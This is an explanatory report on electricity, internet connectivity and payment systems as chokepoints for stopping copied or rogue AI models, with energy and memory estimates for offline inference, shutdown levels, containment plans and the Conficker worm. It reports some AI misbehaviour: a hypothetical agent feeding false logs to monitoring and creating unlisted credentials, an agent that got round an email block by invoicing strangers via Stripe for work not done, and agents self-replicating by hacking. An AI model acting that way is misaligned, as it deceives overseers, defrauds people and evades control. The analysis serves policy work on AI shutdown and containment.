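# Electricity, internet connectivity and payment systems as chokepoints over decentralized AI

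## What a copied AI model needs in order to run and to act

An AI model of the kind that powers a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each part of the model's network affects the next. Developers set the weights through training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on a very large set of examples. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference.

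Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, copy and run. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones.

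In the simplest form of decentralized AI, copies of a model sit on thousands of machines with separate owners, and nobody operates it as a whole. Each machine still needs electricity, and many uses of the model also need a network connection and money. Power supply, internet connectivity and payment systems are all chokepoints, meaning services that many users depend on and that a few parties can cut off. Governments and companies have cut off all three before, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Would the same cuts stop a model that nobody can take back, and how much would they harm everyone else who relies on those services?

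People may want to stop a copied AI model because someone is using it for harm, such as fraud, or because the system itself is a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The system may be an AI agent, which takes actions by itself through software, accounts or machines. A company can turn off its own servers, but strong systems run across many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* concluded in September 2026 that they cannot be shut off at a single point.

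### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A downloaded model is stored on a disk like any other file. When the owner runs it, the computer loads the weights into memory and does arithmetic on them. This doesn't require contacting a central server, so the developer can't stop the model from running by withdrawing permission.

GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual misusers. It does little to stop motivated ones, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The host of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, while the publisher of open weights can only release a new version and hope that people switch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, adds that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning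 the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. If someone stole a closed model, its developer would have the same problems controlling the copies, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein. A single letter was enough because the models were hosted and every request went through Anthropic. If the models had been open-weight, the same letter could have stopped downloads from Anthropic's own site, but every existing copy would have kept running.

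### From the weights to an effect

A copy of an AI model on a disk does nothing by itself. For its output to have any effect, the model needs storage, a chip, electricity, and a person or machine that acts on the output. It usually also needs a network, and often accounts and money. Different parties control each requirement, and the number of parties varies enormously from one to another.

Of the things a copied model needs, storage is the most scattered. Whoever owns a disk with a copy on it controls that copy, and no register lists the owners. Chips are nearly as scattered once sold, with owners ranging from cloud companies to people who play video games. Chip production is more concentrated. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reports that new AI hardware is produced in dozens of highly advanced factories. Control over those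 factories gives control over future chips, but not over the graphics cards people already own.

A building's electricity usually depends on just one utility and one grid operator. Still, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks a power cut last of six possible responses to a runaway system, as the costliest and least precise. Backup power may also keep the site running.

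A data centre has more routes to the internet than a home, which typically has one provider. These routes run through transit providers, which carry traffic between networks; internet exchanges, where networks meet; and the colocation operator, which rents space and connections to server owners. Colgan and colleagues warn that a forced disconnection would have to reach many such private parties, and that any missed route would be a problem.

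An account is a company's permission to do something, such as rent a server, call a hosted model, send email or sell work on a marketplace. The company can suspend an account if it knows which one to suspend. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent, built by a mid-sized firm for commercial cyber operations, that runs on leased capacity and creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship. Nobody then has a complete list of the agent's access, and the firm's monitoring detects nothing because the agent supplies it with false logs.

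Banks check who their customers are, which makes it difficult for an AI model to use them. A cryptocurrency wallet is controlled by whoever holds its cryptographic key, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level. Stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency, can be held in the same kind of wallet, but the company that issues them can often freeze them. They are becoming a common way for AI agents to pay. In *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, Grigera Naón (2026) described a system, still in closed testing, in which an agent pays a small fee each time it uses an online service, without a human typing in a card number. The payments are in USDC, a stablecoin issued solely by the company Circle.

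The final link is the people and machines that turn a model's output into effects. A user may read an answer and act on it, but an agent may have to hire someone. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. No one controls this link as a whole. The closest thing to a cutoff that Barnett and colleagues offer is a publicity campaign asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems.

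### A laptop and a rented server

What a copied model needs depends on where it runs and whether it acts on its own. A person can download an open-weight model to a laptop and run it there. This offline model needs no connection after the download, and the person carries out any action that follows. The laptop's memory and speed limit how good a model it can run. An autonomous agent, by contrast, might run on rented servers, earn money online and spend it on its own upkeep. It may run its own copy of some open weights or buy inference from a company that hosts a model, in which case that company can also stop it.

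| Link | Person with a laptop | Agent on rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and chip | The user's own | The hosting company's |
| Electricity | Home supply and a battery | Data centre supply and backup power |
| Network | For the download only | All the time |
| Accounts | None | Hosting, marketplaces, perhaps a hosted model |
| Money | The electricity bill | Rent, inference, tools, fees |
| Who acts on the output | The user | Customers, hired workers, other software |

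The laptop case is commonplace. The agent is partly a projection, and how near it is matters for how much weight the payment chokepoint deserves. Qu and colleagues describe four stages. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything, and stopping the agent means ending a process or revoking a password. At the second, the agent pays its own way, which requires that over some period

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

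The model still depends on one host or one account, so shutting down that instance can disable it even if it has plenty of money. At the third stage, it rents new servers and starts copies of itself there. The copies survive as a group if new ones come online faster than anyone shuts old ones down. At the fourth stage, it can also revise its own tools and tactics when a platform changes its rules.

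As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, no agent has reached the fourth stage, and agents did poorly in a recent test of the second. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven frontier models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on other purchases, so each would have had to earn roughly $150 a day to break even. Most of them were asleep for more than half the time. One agent's email providers blocked it for sending too many messages. The block held, but the agent got around it by using its account with the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done.

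Three days is a short trial, and the price of $150 a day can vary. Qu and colleagues cite a model with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. They also cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day, though the source is a LinkedIn post. Those two figures nearly balance before the cost of servers and tools. Self-funding seems unproven, but the gap between income and costs does not seem enormous. Long jobs are the main technical obstacle because small early errors accumulate. Most existing agents with their own wallets also depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so a policy change by one platform can leave them without income.

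Work on renting servers is further along. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents software agents that buy their own virtual servers and start new agents after a human launches the first one. The tests ran the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, before any full-scale live release.

### Where an AI system can be interrupted

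In November 2026, while members of Congress were proposing mandatory AI kill switches, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in *AI Kill Switches* that such a switch could be a set of options at different levels. Someone can disconnect a chip or a whole data centre. On the network, they can block a single internet address or break the connections among many. At a higher level, a company can restrict access to its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a hosted model, or block a harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools.

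Every level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown, who need not be the developer. A shutdown at any level can be narrow or blunt, and a blunter one may do more harm to people and services that were not its target. Anyone ordering a shutdown therefore has to work out where the trouble is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism, and how to reach them.

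When an agent runs on rented servers, the hosting company can, at least in principle, stop it, because the company owns the chip and the network connection and can cut off one customer without affecting others. When a model runs on a laptop, the user controls the chip and the harness, the software that lets the model act, and there is no API to restrict. Outsiders can then intervene only through shared services such as electricity, internet connectivity and payment systems, and an offline model needs only electricity.

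Barnett and colleagues likewise write that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if they are confined to data centres. They think it would be much harder to shut down a system that has spread across personal computers, and they are not sure it is feasible at all. The options they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and pervasive cyber weapons. Someone would first have to find the machines. An internet address may lead to a few data centres, but they think the search could be "effectively impossible" if many copies are running on consumer hardware. They give monitoring or restricting AI work in data centres their top rating for technical readiness, which means there is no technological hurdle. Doing the same on consumer computers gets their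 lowest rating, which means there is not even a working prototype. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is probably trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable, but that a global one is close to impossible.

The personal computer is less important than this may suggest. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale. Running the model at scale still takes specialised hardware, which is usually housed in centralised clusters and costs more than most people can pay, and this gives governments a concrete place to intervene. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly says of rogue systems that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially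 more hardware, and that getting the weights out is a further obstacle.

The need for hardware mainly constrains large operations. A fraud scheme with a million simultaneous conversations, or a rogue system that wants thousands of copies of a frontier model, has to rent or seize a lot of powerful hardware that someone else owns. The constraint is much weaker for one person who needs one answer from a smaller model. Even large operations can find suitable hardware more easily than descriptions of it as "centralised" suggest. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

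Kryś and colleagues also expect the point to weaken. Developers are working on peer-to-peer inference, in which many separately owned computers share the work without a central coordinator. A model too big for any one home could then run across hundreds of homes, with no data centre to switch off. Unlike a single laptop, such a network would be vulnerable to losing its connection, because its computers have to keep exchanging data for as long as the model runs.

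## Running a language model offline on a home computer

To run a language model without a network, a home computer needs the weights on its disk, a program that can run them, enough memory to hold them, and electricity. The amount of memory determines which models it can run. Electricity matters most in a power cut, when the user has only the charge left in a battery. Simple arithmetic gives rough estimates of the memory and electricity needed, and people have measured enough home machines to check them.

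### Memory

Weights are also called parameters, and developers usually describe a model's size by how many it has. The memory they take up is

memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers typically release weights with 16 bits each, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, more memory than most home computers have. Quantization makes the model smaller by storing the weights with fewer bits. In a typical scheme, the software divides the weights into small blocks, stores one scaling factor for each block, and rounds every weight in the block to the nearest of 16 levels. Recording one of 16 levels takes 4 bits, so the same model shrinks to about 15 GB.

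Real files are somewhat larger, because the scaling factors take up space and the more sensitive weights often keep extra bits. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in early December 2026, has 35 billion parameters and should take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. According to *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes quantized copies of open models, the 4-bit versions need 20.5 to 24.7 GB. A 3-bit version runs in about 18 GB, and the smallest 1-bit version needs just under 10 GB. The computer also needs room for a cache of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

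Part of a model can stay on the disk. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion main parameters and an 11.5 GB lookup table of word pairs and triples, according to InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*. The model needs only a few rows of the table at a time, and reading them from a fast disk instead of memory slowed it by about 2%.

Rounding a model's weights makes it worse, and the damage grows as fewer bits are kept. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) calls the effect of going down to 1 bit "brain damage". Alex Ellis, who has used local Qwen models in his small software company, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026) that they sometimes get stuck in endless loops or make things up, most often when he rounds their weights enough to fit a consumer graphics card. So a model compressed to fit a home computer may be noticeably worse than the version its developer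 tested.

### Speed

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to read all the weights it uses from memory. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic itself, which gives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

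Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second, limits how fast a computer can run a language model. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so a computer running one with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each has to read 15 GB per token. An ordinary laptop that reads about 100 GB a second could generate at most about 7 tokens a second. Generating 30 tokens a second would require 450 GB a second, which only expensive laptops offer.

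Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, ran 18 small open models on one mid-range graphics card, an RTX 4060 Ti. Their results can be used to check the formula. The card can read 288 GB a second, and a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 3.5 GB. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a limit of 82 tokens a second. The 7-billion-parameter models in the test ran at about 57 tokens a second, or 70% of that limit.

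Mixture-of-experts models get around much of this limit. They divide their weights into many groups, called experts, and a small part of the model picks a few of them for each token. In Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, each token passes through 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share, so it uses about 3.8 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*). The computer still has to store all the experts, since the next token may need different ones, but it reads only about 2 GB per token instead of 17.5 GB.

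The gain is large, though smaller than the formula suggests. InsiderLLM measured 127 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The card reads 936 GB a second, so the formula gives a limit of almost 500 tokens a second. Most of the time here goes to other delays, which matter little when reading the weights for each token takes a long time. On a cheaper RTX 3060 with 12 GB, InsiderLLM had to keep many of the experts in the computer's ordinary memory, and the speed fell to 34 tokens a second, which is still faster than most people read.

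A model processes the user's text much faster than it generates an answer, because the chip can process many input tokens at once. The RTX 3090 processed 4,600 input tokens a second.

### Energy and a laptop battery

The energy a token costs is

joules per token = watts ÷ tokens per second.

*Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) calculates energy per token as watts × seconds ÷ tokens. If a laptop draws 60 watts while running a 30-billion-parameter model at 30 tokens a second, it would use 2 joules per token. A 60 watt-hour battery holds 216,000 joules, enough for 108,000 tokens, or about 216 answers of 500 tokens each. At that rate, the battery would last for an hour of continuous text generation.

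The assumed 2 joules per token is close to an estimate based on a real computer. TerminalBytes ran Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, on a Mac Studio desktop computer. Its graphics processor drew 64 watts and its main processor drew 6. The computer can read 819 GB a second from memory, which limits it to about 61 tokens a second at 4 bits per parameter. If it reached 70% of that limit, as the RTX 4060 Ti did, each token would use about 1.6 joules and the battery would last for 131,000 tokens.

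A mixture-of-experts model does much better. LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026) lists 118 tokens a second for Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B on Apple's M5 Max laptop chip. If that chip also drew 70 watts, each token would use 0.6 joules, and the battery would last for about 360,000 tokens. This estimate is rough because the power and speed figures come from different machines, and it leaves out the screen, which uses power while the person reads.

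Zähl and colleagues measured power and speed together. They gave each model 15 prompts, ranging from one-line questions to requests for a page of explanation or code, ran the set three times, and sampled the graphics card's power draw twice a second. Energy use ranged from 0.27 joules per token for a model with half a billion parameters to 2.48 for one with 7 billion. These figures cover only the graphics card. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model used more energy per token than the estimate for a model four times its size on the Mac, so hardware can matter as much as model size.

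Answers can also be far longer than 500 tokens. Many recent models can reason before they answer by writing out intermediate steps that the user may never see. In tests by Zähl and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B used an average of 879 joules per prompt with reasoning turned off and 3,590 with it turned on, although the energy used per token hardly changed. The energy in a laptop battery would be enough for about 246 answers without reasoning but only 60 with it.

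Running an agent uses far more energy than answering questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines results on a range of difficult tasks into an Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8 27B wrote an average of 110,000 tokens per task, according to the firm's *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). At 2 joules per token, a single task would use 61 watt-hours, slightly more than the whole battery holds. During a power cut, someone with a charged laptop can therefore ask questions for days, but a laptop working through long tasks by itself would stop after about an hour.

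Data centres can produce tokens more cheaply because they serve many users at once. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) gives the amount of data a chip has to read for each token as

weights ÷ conversations served at once + cache for the conversation.

A home user normally has one conversation at a time, so the energy used to read the model's weights isn't shared with other users. Estimates for data centres vary widely, partly because they assume different numbers of simultaneous users. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) puts a 70-billion-parameter model at about 0.22 joules per output token. *Position* (2026), a paper on inference as a way of turning energy into tokens, gives about 3.5 joules for models of roughly that size at 16 bits, and 1.2 at 4 bits, with eight requests at a time. By those figures, quantizing from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per token by about two-thirds.

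Even so, home use costs very little while the mains supply is on. A million tokens at 2 joules each take about 0.56 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a small electric heater uses in half an hour. A computer drawing 60 watts is also hard to distinguish from other household appliances by its power use alone.

### Phones, desktops, solar panels and car batteries

The same arithmetic works for other devices, with assumed values where nobody has published good measurements. A phone can hold a model with about 4 billion parameters, which takes up 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. If the phone draws 5 watts and generates 15 tokens a second, each token takes a third of a joule. A typical phone battery holds about 19 watt-hours and would last nearly four hours at that power. It would produce more tokens than the laptop battery, but from a much weaker model.

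A desktop computer has no battery, so a power cut stops it immediately unless the owner has another power source. The RTX 3090 is rated at 350 watts, and the rest of the computer might draw another 100. At 127 tokens a second, that comes to about 3.5 joules per token. This is probably an overestimate, because the card may not draw its full rated power.

A 100-watt solar panel supplies 300 watt-hours a day if it gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun and a quarter of the energy is lost. A 12-volt, 60-amp-hour car battery holds 720 watt-hours, but draining more than about half of that can damage it. The usable half supplies about 300 watt-hours after conversion losses.

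| Machine and model | Power | Tokens per second | Joules per token | Energy available | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 4 billion parameters | 5 W | 15 | 0.33 | 19 Wh | 205,000 |
| Laptop, 30 billion, own battery | 60 W | 30 | 2 | 60 Wh | 108,000 |
| Same laptop, solar panel or car battery | 60 W | 30 | 2 | 300 Wh | 540,000 |
| Desktop with RTX 3090, Qwen4-35B-A3B | 450 W | 127 | 3.5 | 300 Wh | 305,000 |

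With enough sun, the panel would let the laptop generate text for five hours a day. The desktop would use the same energy in 40 minutes. A long power cut would therefore stop most desktops, but a laptop with a cheap solar panel could still run for part of each day. Heat may become a problem before battery life does. Migdał (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development* that his MacBook became uncomfortably hot on his knees.

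### The strongest models that fit at home

Qwen4-35B-A3B was the strongest choice in early December 2026 for a laptop or graphics card with 24 GB of memory. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that it scored 25 on the Intelligence Index, higher than any other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Three of the models closest to it in size, Qwen3.8 27B, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Inkling 2 Mini, each scored 20. Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts images and video as well as text. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) notes that its licence lets anyone download, modify and use it commercially.

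Many laptops have only 16 GB of memory. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, would need about 7.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 11 on the Intelligence Index, according to a December 2026 article by Artificial Analysis. That was the top score in its class on 2 December, but within two days Qwen4-35B-A3B, which also uses fewer than 4 billion parameters per token, had scored more than twice as high.

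Someone with more money can connect several computers into a small cluster. A cable across a desk is enough to network them, and it keeps working when the internet is down. The extra memory adds little capability at first. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has on the order of 100 billion parameters, yet 智东西 reports that the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B beat it on 6 of 12 tests. Ling-3.2-air, with 124 billion, scored 23 on the Intelligence Index, two points less than the model that fits on one card. In October, LLMCheck ranked 116 open models for Macs with 8 to 512 GB of memory, and the top model needs only 24 GB, though the ranking considers speed and memory as well as capability.

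A cluster is mainly useful if it is large enough to run the biggest open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best of these on 3 December. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It would fill a Mac with the maximum amount of memory, or about twenty 24 GB graphics cards, which is more than a household is likely to own.

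### How far home models trail the frontier

According to *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI, its latest estimate of how far open models on consumer hardware trail the best closed ones dates from August 2025. Epoch AI found that a person with one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

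The estimate is more than a year old, but newer figures are consistent with it. Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026), a Japanese article on a debate about local models, repeats index scores posted by a Hacker News user: 153 for Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, and 152 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. By these scores, the lag is almost nine months.

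Open models are closer to the best closed models when they don't have to fit on a home computer. In May 2026, Epoch AI put open models of any size four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index, and Raschka's December estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days. The gap is wider in computer security, where misuse is a particular worry. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry likens GLM-5.3, the best open model for such work, to closed models from half a year earlier. These shorter lags apply to people who can run the largest open models, usually on a rented server.

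Nine months makes a large difference in capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 on the index by October 2026, with two other models ahead of it. The 13-point gap between Argon and Qwen3.8 27B is over one and a half times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a cutoff forced everyone onto home models, users of the best hosted models would notice the loss immediately, but their replacements would be about as good as the models they were paying for the year before.

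### What needs a connection, and what works without one

A user needs an internet connection only once, to download the model and a program to run it. Qwen4-35B-A3B is a 35 GB download at 4 bits, which takes about an hour and a half at 50 megabits a second. The programs, such as llama.cpp and Ollama, are free and far smaller. A user can also avoid the download by copying the files from someone who already has them, since they fit on a cheap USB stick and the licence allows copying.

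After that, ordinary work with text can continue. TerminalBytes ran Qwen3.8 27B for ten days as a background assistant that turned news feeds into a morning digest and renamed and filed scanned documents. The model can summarise the feeds offline, though fetching them needs a connection. It was the first local model TerminalBytes had trusted with such chores unattended. Migdał used the older Qwen 3.6 27B for programming and for writing under tight constraints, work that a year earlier had required one of the most expensive hosted models.

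Local models can still help with programming offline, within limits. Local Model Watch describes a user who gave a quantized Qwen4 model a development plan and got back a working note-taking app for a drawing tablet. An engineer who designs radio and signal-processing systems found local models far worse than the best hosted ones at that work, and used the local models for simpler jobs such as Python scripts and system administration. Ellis earned back the price of his professional graphics card within two or three months but still does not trust the models to work unsupervised. His experience predates the newest models by half a year, although users were still complaining in December that Qwen3.8 27B got stuck in loops.

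Artificial Analysis tested two models small enough for a laptop, and their scores vary just as much from task to task:

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Nanbeige4.3-33B |
|---|---|---|
| Automating routine tasks (AutomationBench-AA) | 48% | 53% |
| Difficult programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 15% | 11% |
| Working through a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 6% | 30% |
| Expert exam questions (HLE-Diamond) | 15% | 7% |
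| Recalling facts (AA-Omniscience) | 17% | 12% |

The last row matters most for offline users. Of the fact questions it didn't answer correctly, Qwen3.8 27B answered 29% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. It gave about 24 wrong answers for every 17 right ones. The questions are deliberately hard, and the model would do better on everyday ones. But a small model can store fewer facts than a large one, and it normally makes up for this by searching the web. Without a connection, it can't search, and the user can't easily check its answers.

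A person who expects to lose internet access can save reference material beforehand. A model relies much less on what it learned in training when it summarises, translates or answers questions about a saved text. Qwen4-35B-A3B can process more than a million tokens at once, equivalent to several long books, if the computer has enough memory for the cache.

An offline model also stops getting updates. It keeps working, but it has no information about events after its training, and its user can't download a better one. Epoch AI's figures imply that 8 points correspond to four months of progress. At that pace, half a year offline would add about 12 points to the model's gap with the frontier.

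Running offline also cuts off access to remote tools. An offline agent can still edit files and run programs on its own machine, but it can't send an email, rent a server or make a payment online. If it writes a message or program for someone else, a person has to carry the file to a connected computer.

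## Stopping AI computation and stopping AI actions

A cutoff can stop an AI model's computation, or it can stop only its actions, leaving the model running but unable to affect some part of the world. For example, when a laptop loses its internet connection, a language model on it keeps running, but its output reaches only the person at the keyboard.

Computation needs electricity and a working chip. When the power fails, the model stops immediately and the copy of its weights in memory is lost. The copy on disk survives, so the owner can restart the model when the power comes back. Loading a 20 GB model from a fast disk takes about ten seconds. Seizing or destroying the machine also removes the copy on its disk, but does not affect copies elsewhere.

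Losing the network normally stops an AI's actions but not its computation. The exception is peer-to-peer inference, which can't run without a connection. Losing money doesn't affect a laptop whose owner can still pay the electricity bill. On a rented server, losing money stops computation after a delay, when the hosting company ends the rental.

| Loss of | Model on a laptop | Agent on a rented server | What it takes to resume |
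|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Stops when the battery is empty | Stops when backup power runs out | Power |
| The machine | Stops | Stops | Another machine and a saved copy |
| Network | Keeps running | Keeps running, but can't reach customers, tools or new servers | A connection |
| Money | Keeps running | Runs until the rental ends | A new source of money |

Even a complete stop may come too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Switching a system off works, they argue, if people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Once someone has acted on an output, shutting down the model prevents further harm but doesn't undo the earlier consequences. For example, a program that a model wrote will still run on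 any computer that has it installed, even if the model no longer exists.

### Harms sorted by their need for a connection

Cutting network access disrupts an activity more when the activity has to exchange data with the outside world often or needs replies quickly.

Breaking into other people's computers requires a live connection, because each step depends on how the target responded to the one before. Online fraud usually requires a conversation with the victim. Copies of an agent that work together have to exchange messages. An agent that copies itself has to send its files to a new machine over a network, whether it rents that machine from a cloud company or breaks into it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-copying, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and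 Self-Replicate* had shown agents copying themselves in tests by breaking into other machines, which involves no identity check.

Cutting a network connection stops these activities only if they depend on that connection. If a company disconnects its offices from the internet but leaves its internal network running, an AI agent already inside can still attack other machines on that network.

Some harmful uses of AI need only an occasional connection. A model can write misleading articles or malicious software offline for someone to release later. A laptop generating 30 tokens a second for a day produces about 10 MB of text, which a 50-megabit connection can send in under two seconds, so a brief gap in an internet shutdown would be enough to release everything the model had written. Brief gaps would be much less useful for fraud, which requires back-and-forth with the victim. A scam that needs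 20 exchanges might take an hour online, but it would take 20 days if the connection allowed only one exchange a day.

People can move files, including AI models, on portable drives without using a network. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB. Downloading that much at 50 megabits a second takes almost two days, while copying it to a fast portable drive takes about 17 minutes. The recipient still needs hardware that can run the model, and for the largest models this is harder to get than the weights.

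Other uses need no connection. A person can ask an offline model for advice and act on it, or have it write code or produce a design to use locally. A robot or vehicle with a model on board can also operate without one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a model without tools can still cause harm through the people who follow its output, including well-meaning users who trust a wrong answer. Cutting network access prevents none of this, but cutting off payments may make it harder if the person has to buy materials or equipment.

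Offline use is also one of the main reasons to publish weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it as a benefit for places with unreliable internet and for organisations that must keep data on their premises. Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and modifying those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Such groups are also the most likely to be able to prepare for a cutoff.

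### The case for containment

If stopping an AI system's actions is enough to prevent a catastrophe, responders don't have to find and delete every copy of the system first. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a response plan on this idea for extreme incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly but still possible.

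The plan targets what Gruetzemacher calls "survival dependencies", the infrastructure an AI system needs to survive and operate. There are at least five: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and the power supply. A system would need all five to function worldwide, though some of them could be enough for it to survive in one region. Disrupting them would cause more collateral damage roughly in the order listed, and the response escalates in a similar order. Minor incidents call for isolating a system, at most within a single facility. More serious ones justify restrictions on data centres, networks and robots, and only the most extreme justify an emergency shutdown of power and production.

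During this phase, the system may survive as long as it is contained and can't operate freely. Eliminating it is a separate step, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, and should come before anyone lifts the restrictions. Companies are experimenting with something similar on a smaller scale. Axios describes layered defences that stop suspicious agents and shut down the resources they need.

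The main advantage of containment is that it doesn't depend on confirming deletion, which may be impossible. Training a frontier model leaves copies of its weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, so a developer could delete everything and still be unable to prove it. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Restricting who can run the model is also difficult, because a cluster of only a few advanced chips can run a model that may have taken 10,000 to 100,000 of them to train.

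Containment looks most promising for accidents. Gruetzemacher gives the example of several AI systems that react to one another faster than people can follow, perhaps draining a market of money or overloading a power grid. Breaking the connections between them may end the problem, much as a trading halt interrupts a stock market crash. Operators can then fix the cause and reconnect the systems. A short interruption only delays a system that is actively resisting human control, so each restriction has to stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

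### What has to hold for containment to last

Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading across Windows machines in November 2008, was a long test of containment. According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), every infected machine tried to contact 250 new web domains each day for instructions. The attackers could regain control by registering just one of these domains, so the defenders had to block all 250 every day. A group of companies and researchers began doing this in early 2009 and mostly succeeded.

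In March, two small errors let the attackers reach some of the machines and install a new version on them. This version raised the number of possible domains to 50,000 a day and could receive updates directly from other infected machines. In April, machines with this version received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it.

The containment then held for years, and the attackers abandoned the worm, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. National clean-up programmes had made no visible difference, and infected machines seemed to be cleaned even more slowly than old Windows XP computers were replaced.

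The block could stay in place that long because the domains generally had no other use, so blocking them barely affected ordinary internet users. Cutting off a country's internet harms nearly everyone from the first day, which puts pressure on the government to restore access long before a six-year clean-up is finished.

An AI agent might also be harder to contain than Conficker. Machines infected with the worm depended on instructions from people, and police eventually arrested several people involved in the fake antivirus scheme. An agent that runs its own model can keep making decisions after it loses contact with everyone else. But it needs far more memory and computing power than a worm, so fewer machines can host it and their owners are more likely to notice.

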